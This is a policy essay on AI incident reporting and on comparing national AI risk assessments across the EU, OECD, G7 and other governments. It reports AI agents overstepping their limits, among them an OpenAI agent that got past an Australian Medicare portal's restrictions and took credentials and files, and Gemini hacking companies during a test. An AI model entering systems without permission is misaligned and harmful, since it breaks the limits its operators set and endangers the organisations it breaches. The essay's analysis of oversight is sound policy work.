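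*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidance on incident reporting seeks to align with the OECD framework. Christoph argues that developers will adopt European practices more widely if one set of documents can satisfy several regulators. This is plausible for the reporting form, since filling in the same fields twice takes little work, but less plausible for the duty to report, because a company gains nothing by reporting incidents in countries that do not require it.

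The G7's scheme covers companies' general practices. In 2023 the Hiroshima AI Process, which began under Japan's presidency, produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Since February 2025 the OECD has invited those organisations to answer a questionnaire on how they follow the code, and it publishes the answers. The questionnaire asks, among other things, how they assess risks, protect their models and handle incidents.

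An official could use the questionnaire to check whether a developer claims to have an incident procedure and to compare it with a rival's. The answers would not show that the developer used the procedure in August or that it took 29 days. The scheme would be more useful for risk assessment if each participant also reported yearly totals of incidents, near misses and agent-hours.

### Twenty jurisdictions, and nobody to combine the reports

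In a working paper, Schwab and colleagues examined 101 laws, guidelines and strategies, as of July 2026, from 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, France and Germany. The paper excludes the United States and China. They checked each reporting duty for a trigger, a recipient, a deadline and a penalty.

Ten of the 20 jurisdictions had no duty of their own to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI, although France and Germany are covered by EU law. Canada had none, despite having an institute that evaluates models. Of the 27 provisions found, 19 stated no consequence for failing to report. Only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two were European, and the third applied to Brazil's courts. Outside the EU, no developer had a binding duty in force, and no jurisdiction required near misses to be reported.

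Some governments collect AI reports through existing systems, such as those for cyberattacks or financial crime. This is quick and uses regulators who know the companies, but the existing rules still determine what must be reported. An AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not have to be reported at all. Israel avoided this problem in one field by telling financial firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. Officials can later separate those reports from the rest.

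The most important finding for national risk assessments is that no jurisdiction had made any body responsible for combining the reports. Each company reports on its own model, product or service, so nobody would connect several failures of the same model if each was too minor to count as serious.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the EU's draft guidance has a similar gap because it assumes one system and one occurrence behind each incident, and so excludes harm that builds up through many interactions. The paper's example is Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and raised prices without any explicit agreement. In a power grid, several automated tools could respond to the same false reading and make a disturbance worse, even if each tool worked as its maker intended.

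Schwab and colleagues note that some financial rules on operational resilience require firms to group their incidents and look for common causes, but found no equivalent for general-purpose AI. A government could give the job of finding common causes in AI incidents to the office that coordinates its risk register, since that office already receives evidence from every department. The office would need the power to request individual reports, and staff who could tell whether separate failures involved the same model.

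A private effort may fill part of the gap for cyberattacks. The Paris Peace Forum planned to publish an AI-Cyber Threat Index in November 2026 and update it every year, using evidence from AI companies, security firms and public agencies. But contributors choose what to share, so the index could miss the evidence that would embarrass them most.

### Objections to wider reporting

Developers reasonably complain that reporting is a burden. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism that many terms in the EU's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. A compliance team may spend longer deciding whether an event qualifies than describing it. The number of reports is also a concern. OpenAI's review after Hugging Face covered billions of runs. If one run in a million contained a failed attempt to get past an access control, a billion runs would produce 1,000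 reports.

A narrower reporting trigger and simpler reports would solve most of this. Whether an AI system got into someone else's computer without permission is a question of fact, so a developer could report every such entry within days without a legal debate. Developers could report failed attempts as monthly totals, with full accounts of a few. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which laid the groundwork for SB 53, advises governments to design thresholds around their goals. A threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage is reasonable for an alarm about catastrophes but far too high for learning from near misses.

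Incident reports are hard to keep confidential because there are only a few frontier developers. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that the yearly summaries will be anonymised and aggregated. But anyone who reads the news would recognise OpenAI in a summary that mentions an agent breaking into a company that hosts AI models. The state could delay some details or combine cases, but utilities would then learn less about what to guard against.

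Like Australia, the Commission is trying to calm companies' fear that a prosecutor will use a report against them. Its template for developers states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. Aviation goes further, with a confidential system that NASA has run for decades for American pilots and controllers to report near misses. NASA removes their names and gives them limited protection from penalties. India has proposed a national database of AI incidents on the same principle, with no penalties for what people report.

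Some companies will under-report whatever the rules are. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked, according to Fischer and Presta. Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026) reported that an earlier intrusion by OpenAI's models into RubyGems, an online coding service, came to light only in September. It also says that the research lab Transluce discovered attempted breaches of a university library and a public data site.

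Independent discoveries like Transluce's can also help governments estimate how many intrusions go unreported. Public-health researchers estimate unrecorded cases by comparing two lists. Suppose developers report 20 intrusions in a year, outside investigators find ten, and four appear on both lists. Developers then reported 40% of the intrusions that investigators found. If the two lists are independent, developers reported about the same share of all intrusions, so the true total would be about 50. In practice, a spectacular intrusion is more likely to appear on both lists, which would make 50 too low. A range that starts at 50 is still a better basis for a risk score than a count of 20. To make such estimates, governments would need to fund investigators who do not rely on developers for their information.

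The remaining worry is that a full description of how an agent got into a portal could help criminals break into others with the same flaw, and criminals now exploit new flaws within hours. Cybersecurity teams usually tell the owner at once, warn other likely victims confidentially and publish the technical details after the repair. California asks only for a short, plain statement, which would give an attacker very little. Silence is also risky. For 29 days, OpenAI knew that a government server had an exploitable flaw while the agency that could have fixed it did not, and any criminal who found the flaw could have used it.

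## Why national findings on AI risk are hard to compare

Better national reporting alone would not let a Danish official compare Denmark's AI risks with Canada's, because governments have not agreed on what to count. They disagree even about dangers they have studied for decades. *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, from the Swiss research centre CSS, compares how nine European countries assessed electricity shortages, nuclear accidents, pandemics, severe space weather and volcanic eruptions. The countries have similar exposure to these hazards, but their estimates of likelihood and impact differed noticeably. Neighbouring countries face almost the same chance of a severe solar storm, so differences in that estimate probably come from the assessors' methods and scenarios. *National disaster risk assessments in Europe* (Pursiainen and Rød, 2020) recounts the EU's efforts since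 the late 2000s to bring its members' disaster assessments closer together.

### What counts as AI and as infrastructure

The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news reports of AI incidents and hazards and classifies them automatically. It recorded about 2,700 in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The AI Incident Database recorded 233 and 362 in the same years. The OECD's totals are about twelve times as large, partly because they include hazards, which could have led to harm but did not. Growth was about 70% in the OECD's count and 55% in the database's, and an official could correctly report either figure.

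Surveys of AI use differ just as much. In a 2026 McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. EU statisticians, who survey firms with ten or more staff, put 2025 adoption above 40% in two sectors: information and communication, and professional, scientific and technical services. They added a question that year about using AI to make images, video and audio, which may explain some of the recorded growth.

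Governments also define critical infrastructure differently. Britain designated data centres as critical infrastructure in 2024, while American officials still divide them among several sectors. Definitions of an incident vary too. The World Internet Conference counts any infrastructure disruption that AI causes, directly or indirectly, including a two-day blackout that would fall outside the EU AI Act's narrower definition.

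National totals of AI incidents also depend on how many operators have to report, so comparing totals alone can mislead. Suppose 400 operators in one country report 12 incidents in a year, and 3,000 operators in another report 30. The second country has more incidents, but the first has a higher rate, with 3 per 100 operators against 1.

Even the rates can mislead if the two laws cover different companies. Suppose the first country requires reports only from large operators, while the second country's 3,000 operators include 400 large ones with 16 incidents and 2,600 small ones with 14. Among large operators, the second country's rate is 4%, higher than the first country's 3%. Under-reporting could have a similar effect. If operators in the second country reported only a quarter of their incidents, the true total would be 120, or 4%.

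### Threat and risk

Two countries can face the same threat but different risks, as Professional Security's *What experts say about risks* points out. Suppose a criminal group is equally likely to attack the main water company in each, but would succeed 3% of the time in one and 30% in the other. Intelligence analysts in both could correctly publish the same threat assessment, although the second country is ten times as likely to suffer a successful attack.

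Governments also use threat assessments differently. Israel's National Emergency Management Authority combines the assessments of several agencies into one national risk assessment. The cabinet approves it, and every ministry must use it, according to the OECD's *Implementing the Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks*. The Israeli document sets out what ministries should prepare for, so differences between its conclusions and those of the American threat assessment would reflect the documents' purposes as much as the dangers.

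### Different periods

Governments assess risks over different periods. Britain assesses attacks over two years and accidents over five, while the Dutch intelligence agencies judged the chance that loss of control would affect national security "at some point". Periods also change within one country. A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes an earlier British method that included a risk only if it could credibly happen within two years. A risk that first appears in a later British assessment may therefore have been excluded by the earlier method, and has not necessarily grown.

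Officials can convert one period to another if the chance stays constant. Let *p* be the chance that an event happens at least once in two years, which is how the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines likelihood for a given period. The chance that nothing happens in two years is then 1 − *p*. Over *t* years, the chance of at least one event is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/2)

For example, Britain's likelihood band of 5–25% over two years is equivalent, at a constant rate, to about 2.5–13.4% a year or 12–51% over five years. The same failure can therefore get different scores depending on whether officials consider it malicious.

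| Chance each year | If malicious (two years) | If accidental (five years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0%, score 3 | 4.9%, score 3 |
| 2% | 4.0%, score 3 | 9.6%, score 4 |
| 5% | 9.8%, score 4 | 22.6%, score 4 |
| 8% | 15.4%, score 4 | 34.1%, score 5 |

This matters most for incidents like the AI break-ins of summer 2026, which officials could reasonably call either attacks or accidents. If such an incident had an 8% chance of happening each year, that choice alone would move it from the second-highest likelihood score to the highest.

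The assumption that the yearly chance of a failure stays constant is weak for AI. Suppose the chance is 2.5% in the first year and doubles every year. The chance of a failure over the first two years is then 7.4%. A formula that assumes a constant rate would convert this to about 17% over five years, but the true figure is 60%. Governments that want others to use their estimates should say whether they expect the chance to rise.

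The period an assessment covers can change which risk looks worst. Nick Wilson and a co-author compared national risks over one year and over fifty, and also varied the scenarios, the rule for choosing between risks, and the discount rate, which determines how much less future harm counts. The ranking changed with these assumptions. At a 3% discount rate, one of two they used, a death fifty years from now counts as less than a quarter of a death today.

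### Words and numbers

British officials use different words for the same probability, and words for the overall level of risk also vary. BCG's *Trust Imperative 5.0* (2026), a study of how ten governments check their own uses of AI, describes a use that one country's national process rated as medium risk but the agency's internal process rated as high risk. The high rating meant a much heavier review.

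BCG also found that reviewers who are unsure what AI can do tend to treat generative AI as high-risk by default. If one government reports 200 high-risk uses of AI and another reports 50, the first may have more systems that are dangerous, or its reviewers may be less sure what AI can do.

Numerical scores solve this problem only if experts assign them in the same way. Ireland's Department of Defence asks groups of experts to place risks on a grid of likelihood and impact, and trains them to judge consistently. Experts in Dublin and Ottawa would need some shared training before anyone could compare their scores.

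### Secrecy

According to the OECD, a committee in South Korea meets twice a year to evaluate emerging hazards, and the government publishes its analyses. Britain does not publish its technology department's AI risk register. Someone comparing public documents might therefore conclude that Britain had not considered the risk of losing control of AI, although its officials have written scenarios for it.

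Governments are likely to withhold their most alarming findings, so published reports are least complete on the risks allies would most want to compare.

### Who is responsible

Ireland has at least three official assessments that could cover AI. The prime minister's department assesses strategic risks every year and consults the public. The Department of Defence publishes an assessment of national emergencies every three years, as EU law requires. The cyber security agency has assessed AI in public bodies. These assessments could all be correct and still differ on how much AI matters, because a cyber security agency would not be interested in a strategic risk such as job losses from automation.

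At the time of the OECD's study, no single office at the US Department of Homeland Security was responsible for a comprehensive assessment of emerging risks, and agencies used their own methods. The OECD's *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks* concludes that institutions with a dedicated role make it easier to identify such risks methodically. They would also make national findings easier to compare, because foreign officials would know whom to ask what a country's assessment had left out.

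### Political incentives

The American and Dutch intelligence assessments of AI each support their own government's interests. The US government, which wants to protect its companies' lead, warned about competition from China, while the Dutch government, which has reason to justify spending on alternatives, warned about foreign suppliers. A country's published concern about foreign AI is therefore a poor guide to how badly an outage would hurt it.

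Governments also choose which other risks to assess alongside AI. Lidén describes national risk assessments as a genre of security politics and notes that few include military risks. Britain's register includes them. AI could look like one of the most serious risks in a country that leaves out war and only a moderate one in a country that includes it, even if both estimated the same harm from AI.

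### A scorecard for 24 countries

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published an unusually detailed comparison of governments in November 2026. It covers 24 countries, including China, the United States, Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project, and researchers at Chinese institutions wrote the comparison.

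The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country using public evidence up to 31 August 2026. They then used the answers to place the country in one of five tiers, from S (highest) to D (lowest), on each of 22 indicators. For incident reporting, tier A requires an official channel for reports, a legal duty to use it, and a published record since 2024 of officials handling a specific AI incident. A country with only one of the first two gets a B.

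The researchers describe tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". Sixteen of the 24 countries reached those tiers for monitoring risks, but only seven did for sharing information and holding exercises with other countries, six for reporting incidents and near misses, and five for controlling how companies deploy AI.

The method has strengths. The researchers did not combine the results into a national score or rank the countries. They published their criteria, so others can dispute them, and they counted a rule as implemented only when they had evidence of action. But the criteria measure preparation, and using them to measure risk produces some odd results.

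A country with no reporting channel, duty or arrangement for sharing information starts in tier D for incident reporting. If an AI agent then breaks into a government website and officials publish an account of how they handled it, the country moves up to C. If a public database also records the incident and officials respond to it, the country can reach B without passing any law. This is reasonable for a measure of readiness, since the officials have shown that they can respond, but a higher tier does not mean a lower risk.

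The researchers also counted only rules that mention AI, not general cybersecurity laws. The EU's NIS2 Directive therefore adds nothing to a score, even though reports made under it could reveal an AI failure at a power company. Secrecy also lowers a score, because the researchers answered "no" when they found no public evidence, although they warn that an arrangement might still exist.

Allies might judge the same event differently. One question is whether an authority has suspended or restricted an AI system since 2024. The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models would presumably count in Washington's favour on that question, but for the allied companies that lost access, it was the kind of disruption they needed to prepare for.

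### The OECD's maturity model

The OECD compares how well governments manage emerging risks of all kinds. Its seven-step model runs from spotting and assessing a risk, through exercises and planning, to carrying out recommendations. A government can be at one of five levels on each step: nascent, progressing, established, leading or pioneering. The OECD applied the model to Ireland, Israel, South Korea and the United States, using documents, a questionnaire and interviews with officials.

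Israel was at or above the leading level on most steps. Ireland was good at identifying risks, but the OECD found no regular exercises for emerging risks. South Korea had added new hazards, such as electric-vehicle fires, to existing exercises. The United States lacked a direct process for turning assessments into budgets and plans.

These findings show what each government could improve, but they are little help in judging which country is safer. A country may be well prepared because it faces serious threats. The OECD, for example, links Israel's strong system to its difficult geopolitical environment. The American findings are also out of date, since they list the 2024 infrastructure memorandum as a sign of progress and the Trump administration has since paused it.

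### Ten governments' checks on their own AI

The BCG study is narrower. It examines the checks that public bodies must complete before using AI, in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. BCG reviewed public documents and interviewed about 20 officials, regulators, vendors and experts. One agency found 71 points where different teams asked for the same or nearly the same information. New South Wales replaced an assessment that could take 40 hours with an initial one that took under 30 minutes.

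The study is useful evidence that staff may be unable to apply a framework even when they have one. But it averages about two interviews per country, and BCG describes them as illustrative. Salesforce, which sells AI to governments, helped fund and write the study. Both Salesforce and BCG would benefit from faster approvals, so they have an incentive to notice needless caution more than needless risk.

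BCG found that most governments measure activity, such as the number of forms and reviews completed. It recommends measuring incidents, adoption and how long decisions take. It also suggests measuring how many projects pass their first review, as a sign of good risk management. However, a high pass rate could instead mean that reviewers approve almost anything.

### Does having a rule say anything about risk?

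Having AI rules is weak evidence that a country faces low risk, because governments often write rules when a technology is widely used or something has gone wrong. In the World Internet Conference's scorecard, the 13 high-income countries were generally better prepared than the rest, but they may have more to lose if their hospitals and power companies also rely more on AI. A strict reporting law can also make a country look more dangerous because it brings more incidents to light.

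Knowing a country's rules still helps in interpreting its other figures. If two countries each report no AI failures in their water systems, the figure is more reliable in the country where companies must report failures and regulators check. To show that the rules reduced risk, researchers would need comparable failure rates from before and after the rules took effect, or from similar places with and without them.

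### Common scales or national methods?

A common scale would help governments that share suppliers and infrastructure. If one model helps to run power grids in six countries, a joint body deciding where to put backup equipment needs to know which grid a failure would affect most. Common scoring also makes mistakes easier to find. CSS could find puzzling differences between European estimates because the countries had assessed the same hazards. Three government laboratories found faults in their AI tests by comparing scores for the same model.

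But how badly an event harms a country depends on the country's size. A power cut affecting 400,000 people would affect fewer than 1% of Britons and roughly everyone in Iceland. If both governments scored impact by the number of people affected, Iceland's worst disaster would look moderate. A scale based on the share of the population would fix this, but it would understate the same power cut in London, where 400,000 people would need as much help as they would in Iceland.

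A single method could also spread the same mistake to every country. If every ally had adopted Britain's pre-COVID-19 pandemic scenario, which assumed influenza, no country's estimate would have given the others reason to reconsider. Separate methods preserve some disagreement, which is valuable because experts understand AI poorly.

The World Internet Conference favours making national rules, test results and incident classifications work together while "allowing different governance systems to coexist". That position is convenient for China, whose AI rules differ greatly from those of allied governments, but it is also practical. Governments could share scenarios and raw data much sooner than they could agree on a scale. For example, each ally could use its own methods to estimate how many people would be affected if the same widely used model became unavailable for three days, then publish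 the result. Differences between the estimates would show governments where to look for a weakness or a bad assumption.

Sharing scenarios and data is therefore the better place to start. Each government can keep its own scores to guide its spending, as long as it also publishes the underlying figures in a form others can convert.

### A minimal common record

The OECD's incident form and the common fields that the World Internet Conference suggests both cover what happened, the systems involved, and the type and severity of harm. Comparisons between countries also need the size of the group in which the incident happened and why it became known. The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal shows that eight fields would cover the essentials.

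| Field | Entry for the Medicare breach |
|---|---|
| What happened, in plain words | An AI agent got past a portal's restrictions and obtained files that were not public |
| Dates of the event, discovery and report | 19 June, by 12 August, and 10 September 2026 |
| Model, developer and affected organisation | Unreleased OpenAI model; Services Australia |
| What people told the AI to do | Answer a research question; nobody ordered a break-in |
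| Actual harm | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics obtained; no known loss of service |
| Plausible harm, recorded separately | An estimate of the harm if the portal had held medical records |
| Number of comparable systems or uses | OpenAI's count of runs in which a model had live internet access |
| Who reported it, and under what duty | OpenAI, voluntarily |

The form should not ask whether the event was an attack or an accident, or whether the portal was critical infrastructure, because each government could apply its own definitions to the facts later. If Britain and Australia then classified the same event differently, a researcher could see why.

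Estimates of future risk need a shorter record that gives the scenario, a range for its yearly chance, the period covered, the harm in people or money, the responsible office and the date. A government might estimate a 1–4% chance in each of 2027 and 2028 that the AI service that schedules pumps for several water companies will fail for three days. The record would state that about a million people get their water from companies that could not schedule the pumps by hand. Another government could then convert the chance to its own period and score the harm on its own scale.

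The record should also state what the government has withheld. Britain could disclose the date of its latest loss-of-control assessment and the office responsible for it without publishing the scenarios. Its allies would then know that the assessment exists and whom to ask for it.
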